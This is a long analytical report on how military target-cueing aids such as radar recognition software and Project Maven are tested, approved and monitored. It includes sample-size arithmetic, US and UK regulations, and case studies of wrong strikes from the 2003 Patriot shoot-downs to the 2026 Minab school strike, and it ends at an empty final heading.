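Testers use simulation because real radar images are expensive to collect. As *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* notes, someone has to fly a radar on an aircraft. A simulator can use a computer model of a vehicle to calculate its radar image from every side and at every depression angle. Collecting the same images with a real radar would take many flights. Simulation is useful for finding angles at which the software fails, filling gaps in the training library, and checking that a program still works after its code changes.

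Simulation is much less suited to measuring false alarms or final hit rates. Liu and colleagues report that simulated images differ from real ones in background clutter, speckle, and the way targets scatter the pulse. They also criticise the common shortcut of imitating a partly hidden vehicle by setting part of its image to zero. In real images, nearby buildings and trees add shadows and echoes of their own. Zhou and colleagues likewise conclude that the gap between simulated and measured data often limits how directly simulation can be used.

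Engineers can use SAMPLE to measure this gap because it pairs simulated and measured images of the same vehicles. They can train one network on the simulated images and another on the measured ones, then test both on measured images that were in neither training set. The difference between their scores estimates how much accuracy is lost by training on simulated images. But SAMPLE has only 2,690 images of ten vehicle types, and a simulator that matches measurements in those conditions may still be wrong for a wet forest or a new type of launcher. Engineers still need to confirm the hit rate with real vehicles and the false-alarm rate on real ground.

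### Deliberate deception as a test condition

An opponent may try to make targets unrecognisable or create false ones. Zhou and colleagues include intentional interference among the conditions a recognition system should withstand. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of SAR ATR via GANs and Deep Learning*, a review by Arun, Soni and Raj (2026), describes learned radar recognition as still critically vulnerable to attacks on the algorithm.

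Testers should have a separate team try to deceive the system under controlled conditions, and report hits and false alarms separately with and without deception, because an average of the two would apply to neither case. A confidence interval is of little use for the results with deception. It assumes that future cases resemble a random sample of the tested ones, but an opponent looks for the cases that work best. Even if the system resists every method of deception in the test, it may fail against one that was not tested.

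Arun and colleagues report that some of the more robust defences need considerably more memory and computing time. Testers should measure accuracy and speed with the defence switched on, using the computer the aircraft will carry.

### Retesting after an update

A test result belongs to one version of the software working with one sensor. The table lists common changes and what they make necessary.

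| Change | What to test again | What testers can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Hit and false-alarm rates in every condition | Stored scores, without new flights |
| Retrained network or new vehicle types | All conditions and vehicle types, and calibration | Old test images that are still outside the training data |
| New radar, band or image processing | The whole system, on images from the new equipment | The test plan and scoring rule |
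| New region or season | False alarms and calibration on local ground, and hits on real vehicles there | Earlier results, for the old conditions only |
| New onboard computer | Speed, and whether stored images give the same cues | Accuracy results, if the cues are identical |

The software needs a full test after retraining because new examples can make it worse at something else, as they did for the ten missing vehicle types in Shaya's experiment. A test limited to the 30 updated types would have shown only an improvement.

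Comparing overall hit rates can hide such losses. Suppose the old version finds 450 of 500 targets and the new one finds 455. The new version might have gained 25 targets that the old one missed and lost 20 that the old one found. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it is not good evidence of an improvement. If most of the 20 lost targets stood beside trees, a unit that searches wooded country may be better off with the old version. Testers should therefore run both versions on the same images and examine every target that only one version finds.

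The Air Force package was designed to test software that keeps learning in service. After judging each image, the software receives the correct answer and may adjust itself. The package scores each quarter of a mission separately to show any improvement. Wise and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback is always right, while real analysts make mistakes. Software that learns from those mistakes could get worse during a mission, and its last test results would be for an earlier version.

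Retraining the algorithm between sorties, as in the F-35 trial, leaves little time for these tests. An automated test on stored images could detect a serious fault within minutes, but it could not show how the new version performs on terrain or vehicles missing from those images. Keeping the previous version on board would let the crew return to software with a known record if the update performs badly.

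## Testing operator and system together and approving them for use

A test of the software alone, such as one on stored images, shows which places it marks but not what the operator does next. Software that marks more targets can still reduce the share that operators find with its help. Suppose one version marks 80% of targets, and operators confirm 95% of those. Because they know the software misses some, they also find 60% of the unmarked targets, which brings the total to 88%. A new version marks 90%, but operators trust it so much that they find only 10% of the unmarked targets. If they still confirm 95% of the marked ones, the total falls to 86.5%. The new version improves the total only if operators find more than a quarter of the targets it misses.

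A drop in false cues can also matter less than it seems. If an update removes 50 of the hypothetical detector's 100 false cues an hour, but all 50 were on rocks that operators rejected at a glance, it saves operators about seven minutes an hour and doesn't prevent any wrong attacks.

Operators using the software can do worse than the software alone, as Zhou's students did when the 90% aid gave them four kinds of message. A trial should therefore score the operators alone, the software alone and the two together. Scoring the software alone takes almost no extra work, because the testers already have its cues for every scene.

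### Designing the trial

The operators in the test should come from the kind of unit that will use the aid, and they should train with it until they stop improving. Each operator should work both with and without cues, but never see the same scene twice. To arrange this, the testers should divide the scenes into two sets of similar difficulty, then give half the operators cues on the first set only and the other half cues on the second set only. Every scene then has an aided and an unaided score, which avoids the baseline problem of the Florida experiment. Half of each group should start with cues and half without, so that practice and tiredness affect both conditions equally.

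The cues should come from the real software, run on recordings from places outside its training data. If testers scatter errors at random, operators never see the row of false cues along a treeline that they would face in service. The share of cues that are correct should also match service. In an hour of searching, the invented detector gives 18 correct cues and 100 false ones, and misses two targets. If half the cues in a trial are correct, operators learn to accept cues far more readily than they should in that search.

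Operators should also have their normal workload during the test, including radio traffic, other displays and a time limit that fits the target. If a launcher leaves within five minutes of firing, a correct decision after six minutes counts as a miss. The person who authorises fire should take part too, since the most serious errors are those that nobody catches. Operators should also be able to ask for another image, because if they must answer yes or no, they have to guess when they have reasonable doubt.

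| Measure | How to count it | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong engagements | Approved attacks on non-targets, per hour and per 100 non-targets examined | Attacks on wrecks and decoys from attacks on civilian vehicles |
| Missed targets | Targets not approved in time | Targets with a cue that the operator rejected from targets that never had one |
| Decision time | From the arrival of the image to the decision | Faster checking from less checking |
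| Confidence when wrong | Share of wrong decisions that the operator called certain | Errors that a colleague might question from errors that nobody will |

Average confidence over all decisions is a poor substitute for the last measure because it can rise while accuracy falls, as it did in some of the Florida images.

Complacency is harder to test because it develops over a long run of correct cues, and each operator can experience the software's first failure only once. If four of twelve operators overlook the first target that the software misses, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of operators who would overlook it runs from about 10% to 65%. Testers therefore need many operators for this part of the trial, and each operator needs a long session without failures before the first miss.

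A test result also applies only to the division of work between operator and system that the testers used. The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The revised doctrine describes humans as initiating actions in current practice, and foresees systems in which AI initiates them while a human monitors. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. A trial in which operators approve each attack does not show how well they would stop a wrong one that the software had already begun.

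### How many decisions a trial needs

Suppose unaided operators decide correctly in 80% of cases, and the developer claims that cues raise this to 88%. The number of independent decisions needed in each condition is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.88 × 0.12) ÷ (0.88 − 0.80)² ≈ 325

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, so a useless aid would appear to make a difference in one trial in 20. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, the chance that the trial detects the improvement if it is real. A slightly more exact formula gives 329, or about 330 decisions per condition. With half as many decisions, the trial would miss a real improvement of this size about half the time.

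Repeated decisions by the same few operators count for less than independent ones, and the correction for repeated images of one vehicle applies here too, with operators in place of vehicles. If a different group of 12 operators works in each condition, each operator makes 28 decisions, and the correlation between one operator's decisions is only 0.05, the 336 decisions in each condition are equivalent to about 143 independent ones. Adding scenes would not be enough, because even an unlimited number of decisions by 12 operators would be equivalent to no more than 240 independent ones. Reaching the required number would take about 42 decisions from each of 24 operators per condition, or ten from each of 50.

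If the same operators work with and without the aid, differences in general skill largely cancel out, but differences in how much the aid helps each person remain. If the average gain is eight percentage points and individual gains have a standard deviation of ten, a trial with 12 operators can only narrow the average gain to between about 2 and 14 points, however many scenes they examine. Several cueing experiments had groups of 12, enough to show that an aid helps on average but too few to measure the gain precisely.

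Wrong engagements are rarer, so measuring a change in them takes larger trials. To show that an aid reduces them from 2% to 1% of the non-targets examined, testers need about 2,300 independent decisions on non-targets in each condition. They also need 330 real targets per condition. The invented search contains 20 targets an hour, so finding them takes 16.5 hours. At one target an hour, it would take 330 hours.

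Testers can shorten the trial by adding targets, but operators who expect more targets accept more cues. A workable compromise is to measure misses in sessions with many targets, then run some long sessions at the realistic rate to see whether operators behave differently. If they do, only the long sessions are a fair guide to how operators will perform in service.

### Scoring people and software on the same scale

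In the 1990s, the US Air Force faced the more basic problem that people and recognition software were scored differently. Psychologists plotted hits against the false-alarm rate. Engineers could not count the non-targets in a video, and so could not calculate a rate, so they plotted hits against the number of false alarms.

Turner (1995), in *Quantifying Human Performance of a Dynamic Military Target Detection Task*, scored people in both ways. Twelve observers watched recordings of low approaches to military vehicles, made during a 1993 trial in which an F-16 carried prototype recognition software in its infrared targeting pod. The pod's magnified view was only 1.67 degrees wide, which crews compared to looking through a soda straw. The recordings covered four ranges and two test sites. The Florida site had humid air and much visual clutter, while the California site had dry air and strong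 thermal clutter.

The observers rated how sure they were instead of answering yes or no. Turner explains the method with an invented set of 100 scenes with a target and 100 without. The observer calls a target definite in 50 of the scenes with a target and 5 of those without, definite or probable in 75 and 25, and at least possible in 90 and 55. One session therefore gives three points on the ROC curve, with d′ values of about 1.64, 1.35 and 1.16. Turner says a four-step scale needs about a third as many trials as separate yes-or-no sessions for comparable precision. The ratings also show how confident observers are when they are wrong. In the example, the observer was certain of a target in five empty scenes.

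Observers did worse at longer ranges, and humid air made the decline steeper. Their scores on the engineers' measure rose almost linearly with their sensitivity, so Turner concluded that evaluators could use the measure for people as well as software. The planned next step was to compare the observers with three recognition systems that the Air Force had already tested on the same recordings.

Such a comparison shows which of the two is better, but it cannot predict how well the two would do together. If an operator and a program each find 70% of the targets and miss the same ones, together they also find 70%. If their misses are independent, they could find up to 91%. Turner's impression from the 1993 flights was that the software did best at long range, where people did worst. This would be a good reason to combine them, but only a trial with cued observers could confirm the benefit, and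 Turner's worked without cues.

### How the US Army tests cueing with its units

The Army has since moved much of its testing into exercises. In the Scarlet Dragon series, which began in late 2020, the XVIII Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System, the software through which soldiers use Maven's detections. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the series, drawing on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors and on a visit to an exercise. The units practised the whole process, from finding possible targets and selecting the lawful ones to assigning them to a firing unit. They started with simple simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets.

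Developers changed the software in 90-day cycles timed to match the exercises. Sometimes several companies worked on the same task so the corps could compare their products. Company engineers sat beside the soldiers to teach them and note their complaints. A separate contractor, MORSE Corporation, ran continuous tests. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm's performance had declined as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. Some also switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped.

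This is the best published evidence that users can catch a failing aid. It is limited because practice targets stand in known places, so soldiers can learn which cues were right, something they may never find out in a war. Soldiers are also much more likely to notice when the software suddenly gets worse in bad weather than when it has always missed a type of vehicle.

The published results concern speed and staffing. C4ISRNET reports that in the first exercise, soldiers and marines used satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in the open. Passing the target to the unit that fired took 743 minutes. By 2024, according to the corps's deputy commander, it took less than a minute. The shorter time helps against a launcher that can leave within minutes, but the network would pass on a wrong target just as quickly.

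Probasco also reports that about 20 people in the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The published comparison is between exercises and a war, and it covers efficiency but gives no error rates for either cell. Army leaders hoped that the system would let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. With 20 people, that leaves 72 seconds per decision, even if only one person works on each. That is hardly enough time to check another sensor's image and look for signs of civilian use.

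The Army's aided target recognition for drones is at an earlier stage. In October 2026 ExecutiveGov reported that the Army's C5ISR Center, which develops sensors and communications, had tried its software with an operational unit and used soldiers' comments to adapt it to new missions. The centre trains its models on images from different environments so they can find hidden or camouflaged targets. It is also combining them with software that coordinates groups of drones, before a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona.

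Neither the report on the drone trials nor the published accounts of Scarlet Dragon give a hit rate, a false-alarm count or a comparison with soldiers working unaided. The Army may have such figures, and it has good reasons to keep some of them from opponents. Outsiders know only that soldiers helped to shape both systems, which makes the systems more likely to be usable but does not show how often they lead to a wrong decision. Yuma is in a desert, so even an excellent result there would be weak evidence of performance in a forest.

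### Who has to approve a cueing aid

The main US rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the first version to November 2012. The latest public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. As of late October, no public report showed that the Pentagon had issued the update.

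Whether the 2023 directive covers a cueing aid depends on what the aid is part of. Its glossary classes weapons that cue potential targets to an operator as semi-autonomous, as long as the operator selects the targets. But the directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons.

| Where the cueing software runs | Does the directive apply? | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| In an armed vehicle or aircraft whose operator selects each target | Yes, as part of a semi-autonomous weapon | No |
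| In a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself | Yes, as part of an autonomous weapon | Yes, with exceptions such as supervised defence against missile attacks |
| On an unarmed drone, or in software for analysts | Apparently not | No |

Senior review means approval by two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. Congress also requires notice of waivers issued under the directive, according to AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*. An aid that does not need senior review does not need a waiver of that review, so Congress would not be notified of it under this law.

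The last row of the table is disputed. A network that collects images, marks targets and passes them to a missile unit may have more influence on who dies than the missile. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat such software as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions, and also considers the lack of agreement on what an autonomous weapon is a serious gap. For a cueing aid, a rule that covers targeting software wherever it runs would matter more than a wider definition of "autonomous".

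Where the directive applies, it requires realistic tests, including against an opponent who adapts. The display must be readily understandable to trained operators and show the system's status. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as intended, but the directive sets no maximum rate of wrong engagements, and its policy section does not require a comparison with unaided operators. The Department of Defense leaves thresholds and test standards to several of its offices.

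One of these is the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which reports to the secretary of defense rather than to the services that buy the equipment. It approves operational test plans for major programmes and any others placed under its oversight. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued Manual 5000.101 on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual also applies to systems other than weapons, so it can cover a cueing aid that the directive leaves out, if the office oversees the programme. But in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its earlier size. The smaller office can examine fewer programmes closely, while frequent software updates add to its workload.

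The White House also told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to submit standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, by early October 2026. These methods may stay classified. The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. That definition includes no percentage, so a buyer will still have to ask for the hit rate and cue precision.

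The British rule, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, published by the Ministry of Defence in November 2024, is wider in scope and covers AI throughout defence, whether or not it is part of a weapon. It applies the ministry's ethical principles for AI throughout a system's life and requires defence organisations to name a senior officer responsible for this. An analyst's cueing tool therefore needs a responsible officer in Britain even if nobody regards it as a weapon.

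Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions adds a legal review. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is bound by the protocol. The United States is not a party, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons. Cueing software may not be a weapon, but the review should include it if it is part of one or changes a force's method of selecting targets. The article does not prescribe a test or require states to publish the result. To judge whether a force can direct its attacks at lawful targets with the aid, lawyers need to know how often operators using it approve the wrong object, and in what surroundings, which they can't learn from an algorithm's average score.

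### Fielding first or testing first

The first argument for fielding quickly is that crews without the aid search more slowly and may stay exposed for longer. Opponents also change their vehicles and habits, so software that spends three years in tests can be out of date by the time it is fielded. Finally, units discover problems that testers did not think of, as the soldiers did with the weather.

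US policy has moved towards faster testing and approval. MeriTalk's *Army Overhauls Software Acquisition to Speed Delivery* reports that a July 2026 Army memo says testing should "enable, not impede, rapid delivery". Test organisations are to work in parallel with development and accept the vendor's own data when feasible. For counter-drone systems, ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September memo that tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use. The memo allows interim approval when tests point to a low or manageable risk, asks for legal reviews of weapons within ten days, and exempts passive sensors from extensive review because they are not weapons. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes the leaders of Project Agincourt, a programme for autonomous systems, promising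 that competitions, exercises and combat performance will decide which systems expand.

Combat use is a good test of whether a drone flies or a radio link holds, but a much weaker test of target cues, because the most serious cueing errors often stay hidden. Users quickly notice a slow menu, but nobody tells them when they and the software have both missed a launcher. If they attack the wrong truck, the unit may still record it as a destroyed target.

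Even if every error became known, errors would accumulate too slowly to show whether a software update had made them more common. Suppose an update doubles wrong engagements from 1% to 2% of the non-targets examined, and a unit examines 100 non-targets a month closely enough to decide on an attack. The unit would need to use each version for about 23 months to establish the difference. With updates every 90 days, the software would be replaced seven times in 23 months.

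Independent testers can find such errors sooner because they know where every target is and have no contract that depends on the result. Vendor data can be accurate and still come from easy scenes. Independence within the government also matters. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a Senate bill would give a new command for autonomous systems its own operational test authority. That would bring testers closer to users, but also place them under a commander whose task is to expand the use of these systems.

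The disagreement is partly about what to release early. Units can safely try out screen layouts, menus and data link speed in exercises, since users notice most faults in these themselves. An aid that sets where a camera points first can also go to a unit after a short test, if operators still search unmarked ground and confirm every target from other evidence. Before a unit uses cues that will lead to attacks, an independent trial should measure the wrong-engagement rate. A war may justify an exception, but the commander who makes one should know that the rate has not been measured.

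### Monitoring in service

Approval rests on conditions that can change within weeks, so the unit has to keep measuring performance. The Department of Defense requires monitoring to identify when changes in a weapon's design or surroundings call for more tests. It is less clear that projects do this in practice. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a US Government Accountability Office survey of officials on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. Three of the ten did not know whether their project would have continuous monitoring after deployment, and six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Some projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain the uncertainty. The Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI encourage such monitoring, but they are a memo, not a binding instruction.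 The office that helps staff apply them had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

A useful log records the software version, the threshold, the time of the measurement, the score of each cue, what the operator decided and how long the decision took. It includes rejected cues as well as accepted ones, because a unit that keeps only the accepted ones can count its false alarms but can't identify the real targets its operators dismissed.

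Someone outside the unit should then check random samples of rejected and accepted cues against later images or other reports. Suppose a unit rejects 900 cues in a week and the checker examines 100 of them. If five turn out to be real targets, operators probably dismissed about 45 real targets that week, although the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 to 100. Sampling the accepted cues in the same way lets the checker estimate wrong engagements before anyone fires.

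Random sampling is a poor way to find targets that the software did not mark. In the invented search, only two of the 9,882 unmarked objects are targets, so a sample of 500 would usually contain neither. It is more efficient to start with launchers revealed by another source, such as a radar that tracked their missiles, and check whether the software had marked them. Vehicles that the unit has parked at known places can serve the same purpose if they resemble the targets.

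Before the unit starts to depend on the aid, it should set the criteria for withdrawing it. Suppose tests in the area gave a cue precision of 15%, and a checker examines 200 random cues a week, of which about 30 should be correct. The unit might suspend the aid whenever fewer than 20 are correct. If precision is still 15%, this happens in fewer than 2% of weeks. If precision has fallen to 8%, it happens in about four weeks out of five. The cause may be harmless, such as the launchers having left the area, but operators who still expect 15% would accept too many cues either way.

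The aid should be suspended after a single occurrence of certain events, including an attack on a civilian object after a cue, an untested software update, or a move to terrain or weather outside the tested conditions. The programme office and the vendor should not make this decision alone, because both have reasons to keep the aid in use.

A unit can stop using a cueing aid only if it can work without it. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises could switch off a failing algorithm because they were practising. A cell of 20 people that has taken over the work of 2,000 can't search the same ground without the software, and its commander will be under great pressure to leave it on. Units therefore need regular practice without cues, and a plan for which areas to stop searching if they have to switch the cues off.

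## What the record of use in war shows

The logs that a unit keeps for monitoring also help investigators work out which error led to a wrong attack. This matters because each kind of error has a different remedy. A better detector, for example, won't correct an outdated target list or give a crew more than a minute to decide.

### Tracing a wrong attack to its source

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive guide by Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, divides a fictional attack into six stages: data collection, surveillance, identification, selection, strike and assessment. An investigator needs to divide these stages further, because identification alone involves software, stored records and people.

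Investigators first check whether the weapon hit the point the crew aimed at. If it did, they ask what people believed was there, which image or record led them to believe it, and whether that image or record was right.

| Stage | Sign of an error there |
|---|---|
| Sensor | The recording doesn't show what was in front of the sensor |
| Detector or classifier | The recording is sound, but the software marks or names the object wrongly |
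| Fusion | The software joins reports about different objects, or treats an old report as new |
| Database | The stored description of the place was already wrong |
| Display | The system held the right information, but the screen did not show it |
| Operator | The right information was on the screen, and the operator overlooked or overruled it |
| Rules | The operator followed the rules, and they allowed the attack |
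| Command | Deadlines, staffing or missing equipment made the checks impractical |

An error usually has to pass through several stages before anyone fires, so looking for a single cause can mislead investigators. They learn more by asking, for each stage, whether correct work there would have stopped the attack if everything else had stayed the same. They should also examine cases that ended well, because a warning sign that seems obvious after a disaster may have appeared on hundreds of valid targets.

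### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The Patriot is a US air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and classifies them largely by how they fly. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. The Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry, whose summary the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found that the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic request for identification and received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired because they believed they were under attack.

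The radar had tracked a real object, so the first error was in the classifier. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado's flight path met them. The board concluded that these criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq.

The missing reply seemed to confirm the classification, but the board thought the Tornado's identification equipment had most likely lost power. A friendly aircraft with a dead transponder doesn't reply, and neither does a missile, so a missing reply is weaker evidence of a missile when friendly aircraft often fail to answer. If one in ten friendly aircraft fails to answer and missiles never answer, a missing reply raises the odds of a missile only tenfold.

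The later stages offered little protection. The crew had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system, and the training had focused on generic threats instead of false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had to reach headquarters through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of air traffic. The board also found that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified. Even a short delay might have saved the Tornado, because the computer would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a missile, waiting could have killed the crew.

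The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined the Patriot system's record in the war and published a summary in January 2005. Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, with at least eight confirmed successes. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,500 for every missile. If the computers had misclassified only one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, they would have produced about four false alarms, compared with nine real threats. There were more chances for error than sorties, because up to 60 batteries were operating and several could track the same aircraft. The board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions, so even a very rare error was likely to happen.

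The Defense Science Board criticised the poor performance of electronic identification, the weak links between batteries and other sensors, and a largely automatic way of operating that crews had learned to trust. That way of operating suited heavy missile attacks, but this war had few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The Board recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

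A Patriot battery shot down the second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, near Karbala on 2 April. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, found that the Patriot operators had mistaken it for an Iraqi ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre adds that an officer had ordered the launchers to "ready" without realising that the system was in automatic mode and would then fire at the false missile track by itself. On that account, someone did make a decision before the launch, but only to prepare the launchers. The display and the procedures had failed to make the difference between preparing and firing clear.

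### What "Maven" means

People use the name Maven for both Project Maven and the Maven Smart System, which do different things. Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to train algorithms that find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video and satellite images. These algorithms produce cues. The Maven Smart System is Palantir software that combines their detections with other intelligence and helps staff turn them into a list of targets. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, the system combines more than 150 data inputs. Military Times reported in March 2026 that it also recommends weapons and uses Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets by importance.

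A target can therefore reach a commander through Maven without any detector having marked it. An old database entry with coordinates is enough.

### Where the 60% figure comes from

The most quoted accuracy figures for Maven are about 60% for the software and 84% for human analysts. Military Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, describes these as rates for identifying "objects" and reports that Maven's rate falls below 30% in conditions such as bad weather.

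The original article, Katrina Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (February 2024), gives figures from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps for tanks only. People identified a tank correctly 84% of the time and Maven closer to 60%, dropping below 30% in snow. Later retellings present Maven's results as its accuracy in general.

Even the original figures omit most of what a user would need to know, including the number of tanks, the sensor, the version of the algorithm, and whether people and software had the same images. They also lack a false-alarm rate, so nobody can calculate from them what share of Maven's marks were on real tanks.

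The comparison also doesn't show how well analysts do with Maven's help, which is how the Army uses it. It is old, too, and the software has probably changed many times since, because the corps's developers worked in 90-day cycles. No newer public figure seems to have replaced it, and reporters covering the Iran war still relied on it two years later. It is fair evidence that Maven was once much worse than people at recognising tanks in one unit's tests, but readers can infer little from it about the detectors in use in 2026.

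Another program, an experimental US Air Force targeting algorithm, had a worse result. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson told Defense One that the algorithm had been right about 25% of the time in real conditions, while its confidence score was 90%. He blamed the training data, and Defense One reported that the algorithm had been trained on images taken at a slant and then received images taken from almost directly overhead. Shaya's radar networks also lost much of their accuracy when the viewing angle changed.

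Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives against targets in the open. His estimate is one manufacturer's impression and does not concern Maven, but he has no commercial reason to understate what such software can do.

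### The vehicle at Barisha

A case from Syria shows that a correct cue can still contribute to a wrong attack. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi at Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving Barakat, 35, home from their work at an olive press. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that Maven detected their vehicle after the people watching had missed it, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters killed both friends, and Barakat lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand.

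Airwars published this account, and the Intercept published largely the same text by the same journalist as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). Both rely on Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven* for Maven's role, so the two versions are not independent evidence of it. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR but never released the results.

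If the account is right, the detector correctly marked a vehicle. Nothing in the account indicates that the software called the men hostile. Someone wrongly judged the vehicle to be a threat during a raid, with troops on the ground nearby. Investigators would need to know what the display showed, how long the commander had to look, and which rules applied to vehicles near the compound.

The cue still mattered, because the commander might not have attacked without it. Yet a test of the algorithm alone would have counted this detection as an especially impressive success, because people had overlooked the vehicle.

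### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Maven's algorithms also reached the Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compares US strikes in the country in the two years before and after their arrival.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The remaining 19 deaths reflect a higher rate per strike, which could be due to chance. The later rate is 1.32 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.84 to 2.07. The real uncertainty is larger, because this calculation treats every death as independent, and one strike can kill a whole family.

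In March 2017 President Trump also relaxed the limits on strikes in parts of Somalia, giving commanders more freedom to attack and lowering the standard for avoiding civilian deaths. The stricter rules covered about 15 months of the earlier period and none of the later one. This change alone could explain why there were more strikes and more deaths per strike.

Nobody outside the military knows which strikes involved Maven, because that information is classified. If the looser rules had raised deaths per strike to 1.0 and cueing had then halved them, the figures would be much like those in the table. They could also be the same if cueing had no effect or increased deaths. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether cueing reduced or increased harm. The title of the Airwars article says that the introduction of AI "saw increased civilian harm", which is accurate about timing but could lead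 readers to infer that AI was the cause. The data do support the subtitle's claim that there is no evidence of reduced harm.

Comparing individual strikes that used AI with those that did not would give much stronger evidence, but the records for this may not exist. After reports that AI had contributed to strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether it had used AI, according to *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026). If the same is true of other campaigns, even an investigator with full access to secret files could not tell which strikes used AI.

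### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and an adjacent pharmacy in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. The published evidence points first to the database as the cause, although many people took the strike as proof that AI targeting had failed.

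The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Commercial satellite images showed separate walls and entrances by about 2017, and a football field and brightly painted structures a year later, according to The Free Press Journal. An intelligence analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Others reviewed the building several times in the following years, but nobody corrected the database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual input, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

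None of these reports describes a false cue. The sensors had recorded the walls and the playground, and at least one person had noticed a change. A detector that marked the site as a building would have been right, but it would not have identified who used the building. The missiles apparently went to the coordinates that the planners had chosen. The problem was old data, as it can be in a fused picture, but here the data were out of date by years instead of minutes.

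Later checks could have caught the outdated record. Three sources told CNN that the military's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). US doctrine also includes an optional, fuller review of the intelligence behind a target. One former senior official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, it remains unclear whether Central Command carried out this review.

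Bloomberg gave the fullest account of the Minab school strike in September 2026, based on more than two dozen current and former officials. Several outlets have summarised it but add little independent evidence. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, Maven let staff do work on target lists in minutes that could once take hours, and nobody from the teams that assess risks to civilians reviewed the site. The Pentagon had cut those teams, and the order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finish the list.

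### Did AI contribute to the Minab strike?

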